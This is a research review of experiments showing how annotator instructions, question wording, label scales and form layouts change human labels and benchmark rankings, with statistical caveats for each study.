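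The annotators' comments suggest why they did not reliably follow the rule about strength. Several found it hard to compare two sentiments, and one wondered, "does bored trump like?" The rule had replaced one ambiguity (what counts as mixed) with another (which feeling is stronger). Another annotator tried to follow the rules but would have found it easier to go by instinct. A third remembered from the instructions that a sentence about a team winning was supposed to be positive, but marked "Norway beat Sweden at the ice hockey" as neutral because it stated a fact, not an opinion. Many in the minimal group described using a shortcut: they labelled any sentence with a positive half and a negative half "mixed", and some treated the word "but" as the signal.

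Carelessness does not fully explain the errors, because about half of the 28 members of the detailed group who matched at least 70% of the reference labels still chose "mixed" when the rule called for something else. The detailed instructions did help with some other sentences. For sentences whose sentiment depends on which side the reader supports, such as "England lost to France", the majority label was correct 93% of the time in the detailed group and 75% in the minimal group. For sarcastic sentences, the figures were 100% and 86%.

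### Adding examples

In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested whether examples could avoid the problem of wording by showing annotators what to do without another rule. Annotators marked the words in a text that support a given answer. Researchers use such markings to score methods for explaining a model's decisions, and a method scores higher when it picks out the same words as people do. The texts were 100 film reviews and 100 common-sense questions, with three annotators for each.

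Some annotators got only a vague instruction, such as to mark the parts that "support" the answer. Others also got four worked examples, with either a few decisive words or whole phrases marked. Another group got no examples but a precise rule, which was to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in the answer.

On the film reviews, annotators with the vague instruction marked 32% of the words in an average review. The whole-phrase examples raised this to 45%, so annotators did pick up a pattern from them. Chiang and Lee had hoped that the examples with only a few words marked would produce short annotations, but annotators who saw them marked 36%, slightly more than with no examples. The precise rule reduced the figure to 21% and produced the highest agreement between annotators. Neither set of examples improved agreement over the vague instruction. Most of the findings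 about agreement did not hold for the common-sense questions, on which annotators generally agreed more, perhaps because the texts were shorter and common sense varies less than taste in films.

The instructions also affected which explanation method ranked first. Integrated Gradient, one of the five methods, ranked first on the film reviews when annotators had used the precise rule, with an agreement score of 0.47. It ranked third, with 0.34, when they had seen the whole-phrase examples. Another method, Gradient, scored 0.42 with the rule and 0.41 with the examples. The explanations were the same throughout, so the different guidance for annotators changed the ranking of the methods. The gaps between the leading methods are small and rest on 100 reviews. Neither ranking is the correct one, because no independent fact settles which words in a review are important.

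Surgical images allow a better test of correctness. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had 708 crowd workers and 156 employees of four professional labelling companies outline medical instruments in 14,040 images that already had high-quality reference outlines. The annotators worked from a short text, a longer text with fuller descriptions, counterexamples and unusual cases, or the longer text with pictures. The researchers measured how much each outline overlapped with the reference and counted an outline with no overlap as a severe error.

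The longer text did not significantly improve results over the short one. Adding pictures to the longer text reduced severe errors by between 14% and 52% among the crowd workers and at all four companies, mainly on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or intersecting objects. The pictures helped people find the instruments but did not significantly improve the outlines of those they found. Since nobody received pictures with the short text, the study does not show whether the extra text helped when pictures were included.

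Examples improved the surgical labels but did not raise agreement on the film reviews. This may be because a picture of a half-hidden instrument shows annotators something in the image that they might otherwise miss, while the four marked-up reviews show somebody's choices and leave annotators to guess the reasons. If so, an example for an ambiguous benchmark item should be more useful when it includes the reason for its label.

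The choice of annotators mattered more than any of the instructions. All else being equal, a professional's odds of making a severe error were about a tenth of a crowd worker's. A survey of 298 professional annotators found that they expected both fuller text and pictures to improve their work, but only the pictures did.

### Training and feedback

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested three short kinds of training on crowd workers who had to tell whether a person or GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had written a story, news article or recipe. One group read advice to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. A second group practised on three texts and saw the right answer with an explanation after each guess. A third group did the same with three pairs of texts, each containing one human-written and one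 machine-written text. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Krippendorff's alpha, by type of text | Answers marked "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.00 to 0.05 | 50% |
| Written advice | 52% | 0.05 to 0.11 | 49% |
| Three practice texts | 55% | 0.05 to 0.06 | 65% |
| Three practice pairs | 53% | 0.06 to 0.08 | 53% |

Only the practice texts made a significant difference overall, but not for stories, news or recipes separately. They raised people's confidence more than their accuracy, with the share of "definitely" answers rising by about 14 percentage points and accuracy by five. After practice, half of the reasons people gave concerned the content of the text, compared with a quarter without training. The untrained group had taken part in an earlier round, so participants were not randomly assigned to training, which makes the small differences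 harder to interpret.

Agreement did not reliably indicate accuracy. The highest alpha in the study, 0.11, came from people who judged stories after reading the written advice, and they were right half the time. Those who had practised on stories had a lower alpha, 0.06, but were right 57% of the time.

GPT-3 and these accuracy figures are long out of date. A newer experiment gave participants more feedback and had better results. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A randomly chosen group learned after each of 17 pairs whether they had been right, but received no advice on what to look for. Their accuracy was 65.1% and rose during the session. The other group, who got their results only at the end, had an accuracy of 55.4% and did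 not improve.

Feedback also made people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Average confidence was almost the same in both groups, but without feedback, the answers people felt surest about were wrong more often than right. Many in that group had assumed that the more readable text was human. Their odds of answering correctly were nearly eight times higher when the text they found easier to read was the human one. With feedback, the odds were only about three times higher, so these participants were relying less on that assumption.

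The gain of almost ten points is twice the best result from Clark and colleagues, but the studies differ in too many ways to attribute all of it to feedback. Participants chose between two passages in one study and judged a single passage in the other, and the languages, models and participants also differed. Feedback also requires someone to know the right answer, which is easy when the question is who wrote a passage, because that is on record. For an item like the bridge that opened in "May 1987", the benchmark's makers would first have to decide whether "March 1987" should pass. Feedback would then teach annotators that decision, much as a guideline would, and their scores would measure how well they had learned it.

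Training does not remove disagreement about the quality of a model's answers, either. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 annotators trained on examples for half an hour, then scored responses from 1 to 5 using a rubric and a reference answer worth 5 points. The two annotators assigned to each response gave the same score 52.2% of the time, scores one point apart 30.7% of the time, and scores further apart 17.1% of the time. They agreed most on the lowest score and least on the highest. These figures show how much disagreement remained after training, but not how much the training helped, because there was no untrained group for comparison.

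Researchers can also give annotators guidance on each item as they work. *Closing the Loop* (2023) tested this by showing annotators explanations written by ChatGPT for social media posts that might be advertising. Annotators who saw the explanations agreed more on every measure, and even the pair who agreed least improved their alpha by 40%. Accuracy on posts that openly disclosed a sponsor rose by only 3.45%, and annotators still missed some disclosure hashtags that the explanations had highlighted. Some of the extra agreement may come from people following the same explanation, whether or not it was right.

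### Length, fatigue and unread instructions

Longer guidance was not consistently more effective in these experiments. The precise rule that did best on film reviews was one sentence long. The longer text about surgical instruments had no measurable effect, while the long guidelines on hate speech coincided with a very large rise in agreement. None of the experiments varied length while keeping the rules the same, so they cannot show whether length itself does harm. Guidance helped most when it settled a question that annotators had been answering differently, or showed them something they had been overlooking.

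Some annotators do not read even short instructions. Chiang and Lee warned workers that they would reject any submission with no words marked. Among workers with approval rates above 80% from past employers, about 17% of submissions on the common-sense questions still had no words marked. Among those with rates above 95%, only about 1.7% of workers submitted answers with no words marked. Chiang and Lee then picked reliable workers by hand for their comparison of instructions, so the results come from people who were probably paying attention. The same guidelines may help less in a benchmark whose annotators are chosen less carefully.

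Annotators may also read the instructions once without consulting them again as they work. In AmbiSent's detailed group, 45% agreed that they had often checked the instructions during the task, and 45% disagreed. Röttger and colleagues put their guidelines behind a link, which makes them easy to skip, but the high agreement between annotators who were given the link suggests that most of them opened it.

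*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares labels from experts, students, crowd workers and language models. It reports systematic misinterpretations despite the guidelines, and attributes them to passages that were still ambiguous. The researchers assumed that clear instructions had reduced errors overall, but they did not test this.

Fatigue could plausibly explain why detailed rules fail, but the evidence is indirect. Äyräväinen and colleagues suggest that long instructions may overload people's memory and lead them to take shortcuts. Annotators in the detailed group described the volume of work as overwhelming, but some annotators in the minimal group also complained of fatigue and boredom, so the manual cannot be the only cause of the fatigue. Because every annotator saw the sentences in a random order, comparing early and late labels in each group would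 show whether annotators given the detailed rules abandoned them as they tired or never adopted them.

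## Experiments that vary how the question is worded

People can answer two questions differently even when both depend on the same standard. For example, a school might ask its staff whether a pupil's skirt is short, or show them a dress code that forbids short skirts and ask whether the pupil has broken it. The answers should match, because whether the pupil broke the code depends only on the skirt's length. In experiments with questions like these, people say yes more often when asked whether something has a feature than when asked whether it breaks a rule against that feature.

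### Features and violations

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of question in four invented settings: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments on an online forum. Each rule could be broken by any of three features. For example, a meal was unfit to serve if it was high in sugar, contained a significant amount of fried food, or included less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. There were 2,000 images or comments for each setting, and 20 people judged each one under each version of the question.

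One group got the feature question. They said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers then applied the rule themselves and counted a violation if a person had reported any of the features. Another group got the violation question. They read the rule, said whether the meal, dog, outfit or comment broke it, and marked the features that justified their answer. (Balagopalan and colleagues call the two conditions "descriptive" and "normative", but by "descriptive" they don't mean asking for annotators' own views.)

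The feature question produced more violations in all four settings. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each object separately and found significantly different labels for between 3.5% (comments) and 37.8% (meals) of them. The 3.5% is weak evidence by itself, because a test at the 5% level can flag up to 5% of objects even when the wording has no effect, so the evidence of an effect for comments comes from the average gap.

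For most kinds of object, wording mattered more when the object was contentious, which the study defines as having at least 20% disagreement on the feature question. The two questions gave significantly different labels for 63% of contentious meals. This fits the expectation that ambiguous cases are the most sensitive to wording. Comments were an exception, as the labels differed significantly for 4.9% of the uncontentious ones, a higher rate than for comments overall.

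People asked the violation question also knew more about the purpose of the task, which might explain the gap. For example, "high skin exposure" could mean one thing for an office and another for an evening with friends. To test this, a third group answered the feature question with added context, such as that the aim was to find meals that were "healthy and wholesome". Their answers still differed significantly from the violation group's, both on average and on as many as half of the contentious objects. For meals and dogs, the context did not significantly change the feature answers. The added context was therefore not enough to close the gap. However, it did not state the rule, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reading a rule from the effect of having to give a verdict.

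Two smaller checks ruled out other explanations. Asking whether an object complied with the rule, instead of whether it violated it, made no significant difference. Whether people gave their verdict before or after the reasons did not matter either.

The way the researchers combined the feature answers could also inflate the number of violations. If someone wrongly reports each of three features 10% of the time, 27% of faultless objects will count as violations (1 − 0.9³). But this cannot be the whole explanation, because people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often when asked the feature question. However, people who had just said that a meal broke no rule had an obvious reason not to report any forbidden features, which weakens that comparison.

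Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they have to deliver a verdict. A mistake about a fact merely misdescribes the world, while a wrong verdict may harm somebody. Suppose an annotator is 60% sure that a skirt counts as short. If a false yes and a false no are equally bad, the annotator should say yes. If a false yes is twice as bad, they should say yes only when they are more than two thirds sure, so they should say no. In general, the threshold is

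$$
\frac{\text{cost of a false yes}}{\text{cost of a false yes} + \text{cost of a false no}}
$$

This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the study did not measure the harm caused by wrong verdicts. The gap was also larger for meals than for clothing, even though a wrong verdict on a photo of lunch seems less likely to hurt anyone than one on a person's outfit.

Neither set of labels is simply correct. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the violation answers as the target because they are interested in systems that reproduce human verdicts. Measured against those answers, image and text classifiers trained on feature answers predicted too many violations, and their accuracy fell about as much as it did when 20% to 40% label noise was added to the training data. The researchers leave open whether people should establish the facts and then apply the rule, or reach a verdict and then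 justify it.

The size of the effect may not carry over to other datasets. The researchers deliberately picked objects in which at least one feature was arguably present, so borderline cases were probably more common than usual. They also recruited people for the conditions in successive batches on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, rather than assigning each person at random. They found that demographic differences between the groups did not explain the result.

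### A rubric made of yes/no checks

Many rubrics replace one verdict with a list of yes/no checks, so they resemble the feature question. What follows is an inference from the results of Balagopalan and colleagues, who did not study the grading of models' answers.

Suppose a medical answer should fail if it makes an unsupported claim, leaves out a necessary warning, or uses terms that a patient would not understand. When asked directly, 40% of annotators say that a certain answer fails. If a checklist of these three faults adds 20 percentage points, roughly the largest average gap in the experiment, 60% will report at least one fault, and the majority label will change from pass to fail. A uniform shift of that size would change the label of every answer that between 30% and 50% of annotators would fail when asked directly. If one model produces more of these borderline answers than another,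 the checklist could also change which model ranks first.

The effect could reverse when checks look for merits, because an annotator who readily says yes to "Does the answer mention the main side effect?" gives the model a point. The gap might also be smaller for AI benchmarks if annotators are less reluctant to fail a program's answer than to accuse a person of breaking a rule. Benchmark makers could test this by giving some annotators the checklist and others the overall question, on the same sample of answers.

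A checklist shows which criterion annotators disagree about, which is useful even if it makes grading harsher. But its total is not necessarily a more objective version of the overall verdict.

### Which small changes matter

Language models often change their answers when a prompt is reworded. This is a problem for AI graders, which are supposed to give stable judgements. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using ideas from the psychology of framing. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) tests whether people react to the same changes.

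Annotators rated how offensive a text was on a five-label scale, or chose one of 13 labels for the emotion it expressed. For each task, the researchers wrote a basic question and nine variations. Ten people answered each version for each text, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task. The table shows which variations significantly changed the distribution of people's answers.

| Change to the basic question | Offensiveness | Emotion |
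|---|---|---|
| Different words for the labels | Changed | Changed |
| Seven-point scale instead of five labels | Changed | Not tested |
| Labels in a different order | Changed (reversed) | No significant change (shuffled) |
| Added definitions | Changed (task and labels) | No significant change (task only) |
| Request for a confidence score | Changed | No significant change |
| Request to be careful | No significant change | Changed |
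| Misspelled labels | No significant change | Changed |
| Labels in capitals | No significant change | No significant change |
| "And" instead of "or" before the last label | No significant change | No significant change |
| Request for a justification | Not tested | No significant change |

New label words affected people's answers in both tasks, but some of them also changed the meaning. In the emotion task, "trust" became "confidence", "relief" became "release" and "boredom" became "monotony". Someone who thinks a writer trusts a friend may reasonably not choose "confidence". Reversing the offensiveness scale is a better test of wording alone, because the options stayed the same. People's answers still changed, which could happen if some annotators settled for the first label that seemed good enough.

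The weaker results need some caution because Li and colleagues ran 18 tests. At the 5% level, about one false positive would be expected even if no variation had any effect. The results for reversed order, the confidence request and the request to be careful were all significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. The tests also treated answers to different texts as independent, although each annotator labelled 20 texts, so a few unusually strict annotators in one group could look like an effect of the wording.

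To compare people with models, Li and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions of answers differ. It is 0 if they are identical and higher the less they overlap. The average divergence between answers to the basic question and answers to a variation was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the five language models. Much of this difference may come from sample size rather than from people being more sensitive to wording, because the researchers collected ten human answers per text and version, and 100 from each model.

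Suppose that half of all people would call a certain text offensive, whichever wording they saw. If a researcher asks two separate groups of ten, chance alone will make their results differ. The standard deviation of the difference is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10}} \approx 0.22
$$

or 22 percentage points. With groups of 100, it is only 7 points. Ten people can therefore appear to react strongly to a new wording that has no effect on them.

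The variation between the scores is more informative. Across the changes, the standard deviation of the divergence was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models. People's scores were about equally high whatever the researchers changed, as one would expect if most of the divergence came from the small samples. The models' scores depended much more on which change was made. Li and colleagues conclude that people are affected by wording but seem less brittle than models. A fairer comparison would use only ten answers from each model, or give the basic question to a second group of ten people to see how much answers vary when the wording stays the same.

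These results don't show which wording is best, since neither task has an independent right answer. The models were also fairly small, and the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, reacted least to the changes. The models' answers were generally closer to people's when both received the same wording. This is useful for validating AI graders, because if a benchmark gives its annotators one question and its AI grader another, some of the disagreement between them may come from the difference in wording.

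The connection between wording and ambiguity also appears in models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compares texts that three human coders labelled identically with texts that at least one coder labelled differently. Across several versions of a prompt, a model's labels generally varied more on the disputed texts, although the strength and direction of this pattern differed between models. Explicit classification rules in the prompt were associated with slightly higher agreement between models and people, by about 0.03, and standardised label wording with a gain about half that size.

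### Definitions that groups read differently

The experiments above compare average answers, but a definition may also affect some annotators more than others. In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) tested this with guidelines from four earlier studies on identifying arguments in text. One guideline was not public, so they reconstructed it from its description in the original paper. They adapted the other three so that annotators could use all four on the same material.

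The participants were 1,013 Americans in four groups of similar size: liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. Each person received one of the four guidelines at random and labelled about ten sentences. The full set had 600 sentences from web documents, half about cloning and half about the minimum wage. One person from each group labelled each sentence under each guideline, giving 16 labels per sentence.

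| Guideline | What annotators had to look for | Significant differences in labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An opinionated claim, regardless of its position on the topic | None |
| 2 | A statement that clearly supports or contests the topic | By politics and gender |
| 3 | Evidence or reasoning for or against the topic | By politics, gender and age |
| 4 | Evidence that clearly supports or contests the topic | By politics, gender and age |

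Under the last three guidelines, men accepted more sentences as claims or arguments than women did, and conservatives accepted more than liberals did. Conservative men accepted the most. All of the guidelines use ordinary, apparently neutral terms, and none mentions gender or political views. Neutrally worded definitions can therefore still affect groups differently.

Agreement between the groups was low under the first guideline too, even though they used its labels at similar rates. Two groups that each accept 300 of 600 sentences have the same acceptance rate even if they accept opposite halves. Benchmark makers who compare only the groups' average scores could wrongly conclude that the guideline is neutral and that the groups understand the definition in the same way.

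One of the sentences was "The White House proposed to increase minimum wages to $10.10." All four annotators using the strictest guideline (4) rejected it. With guideline 3, both conservatives labelled it a supporting argument and both liberals said it was not an argument. With guideline 1, everyone except the conservative woman called it a claim. Each group had only one annotator per guideline for this sentence, so the labels illustrate how readings can differ but are too few to show how conservatives or liberals in general would label it.

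The guidelines varied in several ways at once, so the experiment does not show which words caused the differences. Jakobsen and colleagues argue that complexity alone does not explain the pattern. Their evidence that the first guideline is less divisive is also limited, because finding a significant gap under one guideline but not under another does not prove that the gaps differ in size.

The choice of annotators can make one group's reading the reference answer in a benchmark. Jakobsen and colleagues compared their new labels with the original labels for the same sentences. Under three of the four guidelines, liberals' labels matched the originals best. If a benchmark used those original labels as its answer key, an annotator or model whose labels followed conservative men's reading of the definition would appear less accurate. Jakobsen and colleagues recommend recruiting a more varied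 group, which would help reveal such differences but would not resolve them if the benchmark kept only the majority label.

### Wording copied into test items

The wording of instructions can also affect a benchmark before anyone grades an answer. In the early 2020s, crowd workers wrote the questions or conversations for most benchmarks of language understanding, and studies from that period found that these workers copied phrases from their instructions. Because graders usually choose from fixed options rather than writing freely, the size of this effect is a poor guide to how much wording affects grading.

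Hansen and Søgaard (2021), in *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, examined a set of conversations about films in which one person played a digital assistant and another played the user. The assistants' 324-word guidelines contained forms of the word "like" 20 times. The assistants used the word in their first turn in 72% of the conversations, and when they did, 58% of users' first replies also contained it. In a separate experiment, the researchers collected 120 replies to film questions worded with "like", "love" or "prefer", and found that people tended to repeat the verb they had seen.

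This repetition made the test easier for models, though perhaps not by much. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 79.1 at detecting statements of preference in the original conversations. Replacing "like" with "love" lowered the score only to 78.8, while the much odder phrase "am out of this world passionate about" lowered it to 73.8. On Reddit comments, BERT scored 65.9. Training it with several synonyms for "like" raised that score to 67.5, so the repeated word has been shown to explain only a small part of the gap between the two sources.

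The order of instructions also had an effect. In a set of conversations about booking cinema tickets, people mentioned the film before the city 75% of the time when their guidelines listed the film first, and 57% when the guidelines listed the city first.

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, found similar copying in 14 language benchmarks. On average, about 73% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions followed their most common word pattern, and so did about 61% of the items that crowd workers wrote. In a benchmark that tested models on how long events last, all three examples began with "how long", and 87.6% of the finished questions had the same form, although writers could have asked about "the duration" or "how much time".

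Some of these patterns might reflect natural ways to ask about a subject. To test this, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions from instructions with and without examples. The "how long" form made up 68% of the questions about duration when the instructions included examples and 38% when they did not. In another task, removing the examples reduced the share of questions asking for a name from 32% to 8%. The experiment was small, but it suggests that the examples caused part of the repetition.

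Models trained on the full datasets generally scored higher on items that followed the pattern. The average advantage was about 7% for a smaller version of T5, a language model from the same period, and about 3% for a larger one. These models are now far out of date, and current models may be less sensitive to such patterns, since the gap was smaller for the larger version of T5.

Parmar and colleagues suggest giving each writer a different random selection of examples. That makes sense when a benchmark needs varied questions, but in grading it could teach annotators different standards. One annotator might see an example that accepts "March 1987" for "May 1987", while another sees one that rejects a similar answer.

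## Experiments that vary the form: screens, order, scales and comparisons

Annotators who read the same definitions can still give different labels if the form splits the questions across more screens, asks them in another order, or offers a different scale.

### Two questions in five layouts

Kern and colleagues tested this with 917 American crowd workers, who judged whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone first read the same definitions and examples, and could reopen the definitions at any time. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. Three people labelled each of 3,000 tweets in every layout. The researchers deliberately included many tweets that earlier annotators had disagreed about.

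| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Whole batch for hate speech, then again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Whole batch for offensive language, then again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

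The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. Some annotators may have satisficed by ticking one box and moving on. Seeing the two labels together may also have led people to focus on how they differ and treat them as alternatives. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the researchers regret not adding a single-screen version with the labels in reverse order.

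Some tweets also received different majority labels under different layouts. When Kern and colleagues compared these labels for each pair of layouts, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.63 and 0.74 for offensive language and between 0.48 and 0.60 for hate speech. Two groups of three people would disagree somewhat even on identical forms, so the overall percentages, which are based on about 9,000 judgements per layout, are better evidence that layout matters.

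The researchers then trained copies of the language model BERT on the labels from each layout and tested them on labels from all five layouts together. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it. The copies scored between 77.2% and 80.2% on offensive language, with the single-screen copy lowest, and between 68.1% and 70.4% on hate speech. Training and testing on labels from the same layout gave no advantage.

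The layout used to collect the test labels did affect how well the same model scored. On labels from the single screen, models scored below average for offensive language, but for hate speech they scored higher than on any other layout's labels. Kern and colleagues found no layout that was clearly best, and suggest using several. That would stop one layout from determining the score, but it would not show which labels were closest to what the benchmark's makers meant.

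### Which question and which item come first

Kern and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the same two questions, in which annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Order had a smaller, opposite effect on the offensive label, which annotators gave to 33.8% of tweets when that question came first and 35.4% when it came second. A general tendency to say yes to the first question therefore doesn't explain both results. People who had already marked a tweet as offensive may have felt that they had registered their disapproval, and kept "hate speech" for worse cases.

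The order of the two screens had a smaller effect in the five-layout experiment, with a significant difference of 1.4 percentage points for hate speech and almost none for offensive language. The order of whole batches mattered more. Both labels were more common in the first pass through the tweets than in the second, by 1.7 points for hate speech and 4.6 points for offensive language. Boredom or fatigue could explain this, though Kern and colleagues did not test for either.

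Later work cited in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found that the order in which annotators see the items also affects the labels. If annotators graded all of one model's answers before another's, any change in their strictness would look like a difference between the models. Giving each annotator the answers in a different random order spreads that change across the models, although it does not make any single label more accurate.

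### Checking an answer that is already filled in

Some forms come pre-filled with an answer, often from a language model, and the annotator only has to approve or correct it. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 American crowd workers do this. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a greenhouse gas figure that the form attributed to an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. The rules for a valid figure stayed at the bottom of the screen. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures by hand, so they knew which were wrong and why.

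Beck and colleagues varied three things at random. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to reject it. Half saw three correct figures at the start, and the other half saw three wrong ones. Half could earn a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. They measured performance on the remaining seven tables, four with wrong figures and three with correct ones.

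The typing requirement made a clear difference, but the opening figures and the bonus did not. People who had to type in the right value rejected fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong ones but also wrongly rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and an analysis that accounted for annotators' characteristics found no difference.

A grading form that requires a written reason only for "incorrect" might have a similar effect. Annotators would mark more doubtful answers correct, such as "March 1987" for the bridge that opened in May, and scores would rise most for the models with the most doubtful answers.

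How well people checked the figures depended heavily on the kind of problem:

| Figure on the screen | Right decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% rejected it | 18% accepted it |
| Right table, wrong year or emissions category | 77% rejected it | 23% accepted it |
| Breaks one of the stated rules | 31% rejected it | 69% accepted it |
| Correct, but only a technical distinction shows why (one table) | 21% accepted it | 79% rejected it |

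Majority voting would make the rule-breaking errors more common. If 69% of people accept a wrong figure, a majority of three independent voters will accept it about 77% of the time (0.69³ + 3 × 0.69² × 0.31). Beck and colleagues also warn that agreement can overstate the quality of prefilled labels, because everyone has seen the same suggestion.

Annotators' attitudes to AI, which about 1,200 participants had reported in a survey a week earlier, also mattered. Those who viewed AI favourably accepted more errors, while sceptics were more accurate overall but also rejected more correct figures. Every group saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether prefilled answers made people less accurate than an empty box would have. The technical cases may simply have been too hard for people without training in emissions reporting. Beck and colleagues suggest that, where the extra work is a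 problem, one group could judge the suggestions and another could correct those the first group rejects.

### Inserting a word or writing a question

In *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations*, Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues (2023) compared two forms that were meant to produce the same set of labels but required annotators to do quite different things. Annotators had to say how one sentence relates to the next when no linking word makes the relation explicit. For example, if one sentence reports Caesar's assassination and the next reports new civil wars, the wars may be a result of the killing, or the writer may just be adding another event.

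Lay annotators find the technical names for these relations hard to use, so both forms are worded in everyday language. In the linking-word form, people insert an expression such as "consequently" or "in addition", then choose a less ambiguous one from a list. In the question form, they use an opening such as "What is the result of" to turn one sentence into a question that the other answers. The researchers then convert both kinds of response into the same set of technical labels.

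Ten people used each form to label about 1,200 pairs of sentences. After labels chosen by only one person were removed, the two forms shared at least one label for 88% of the pairs, but their full sets of labels matched for only 6%. Many of the differences can be traced to the wording of the forms. In the linking-word form, "Despite this" fits most contexts, which inflated the number of concession labels. In the question form, the opening "After what" confused people about which event came first.

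Some differences were not errors of this kind. In speeches from the European Parliament, 36% of the relations labelled as simple additions with the question form came out as results with the linking-word form. Annotators had often inserted "considering this", which introduces a speaker's conclusion, and the question form had no opening that could express such a conclusion.

People using the linking-word form agreed with each other slightly more on every type of text, but their labels were not always closer to the experts'. On Wikipedia text, labels from the question form included at least one that trained annotators had also chosen on 89% of pairs, compared with 85% for the linking-word form. On text from an established reference collection, the linking-word form scored higher, at 57% to 49%. Pyatkin and colleagues note that each form did better on the kind of text its developers had originally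 tested it on.

The two forms were most useful together. Because the linking-word form produced too many "result" labels, the researchers simulated sending only those pairs to the question form. This raised the share of Wikipedia pairs with a label in common with the experts from 85% to 91%. Different people used the two forms (199 for linking words and 43 for questions), and the researchers did not assign them at random, which weakens the comparison.

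Models trained on linking-word labels were less accurate when tested on question-form labels for the same texts. This seems to conflict with the tweet experiment, where matching the layouts did not help. One reason may be that these forms differ much more than two arrangements of the same boxes. But no model was trained on question-form labels alone. Those labels were also less consistent, so they may have been harder for any model to predict.

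### Four templates for the same images

In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared four templates for judging whether an image matches the text prompt it was made from. Forty annotators gave about 108,000 answers on images from the same four models. The prompts came in two sets of about 1,000, one drawn from existing datasets and one written to test particular skills, such as counting or showing the right colours. Three people judged each image or pair of images, and they could answer "unsure" in every template.

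| Template | What the annotator does | Alpha, existing prompts | Alpha, skill prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | Rates how consistent the image is with the prompt | 0.36 to 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.59 |
| Word marking | Marks each word of the prompt as matching the image or not | 0.66 to 0.82 | 0.67 to 0.72 |
| Question checks | Answers automatically generated questions about the image | 0.57 to 0.72 | 0.70 to 0.75 |
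| Side by side | Picks which of two images matches the prompt better | 0.39 to 0.54 | 0.49 to 0.60 |

The ranges cover the different models, or pairs of models for the side-by-side template. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the two detailed templates, word marking and question checks, are more reliable. On the five-point scale, annotators have to decide for themselves how many points to deduct for a fault. For "The raccoon holds the cat", three people all thought the same image was imperfect, but they scored it 2, 3 and 4. Another annotator took a point off a picture of a giraffe that matched its prompt, possibly because it was in black and white.

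Detailed questions leave less room for such differences, but they can fail to test what the prompt describes. For "A wood carving of an owl", annotators had to say whether the image showed an owl, whether it showed a wood carving, and whether the carving was made of wood. They could agree perfectly that an image of a live owl beside a wooden carving of a bear passed all three checks. For "A church without a steeple", one question was whether the church had a steeple and another was whether the steeple was missing, so a faithful image could lose credit on the first.

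Word marking can produce disagreement about details even when annotators agree about the image. One prompt asked for an image with more shirts than pizzas. All three annotators seemed to think the image had the quantities wrong, but they marked different words as the mismatch.

The choice of template also changed which model came last. These are the average scores on the existing prompts, converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

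| Model | Five-point scale | Word marking | Question checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| SD1.5 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Muse | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Imagen | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Imagen came last on the five-point scale, just behind Muse, but second on question checks. SD1.5 was a close second on the five-point scale and last on question checks. This reversal was statistically significant in both directions, with SD1.5 better on the five-point scale and word marking, and Imagen better on question checks and side-by-side comparisons. All four models are now outdated, but the images were the same throughout, so the reversal comes from how people judged them.

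The "unsure" option may have contributed. On word marking, 43.5% of the ratings for Imagen were "unsure", compared with 13.4% for SD1.5, so how those ratings are scored could affect the gap. On the skill prompts, however, the three templates that score images individually all put Muse first and SD1.5 last.

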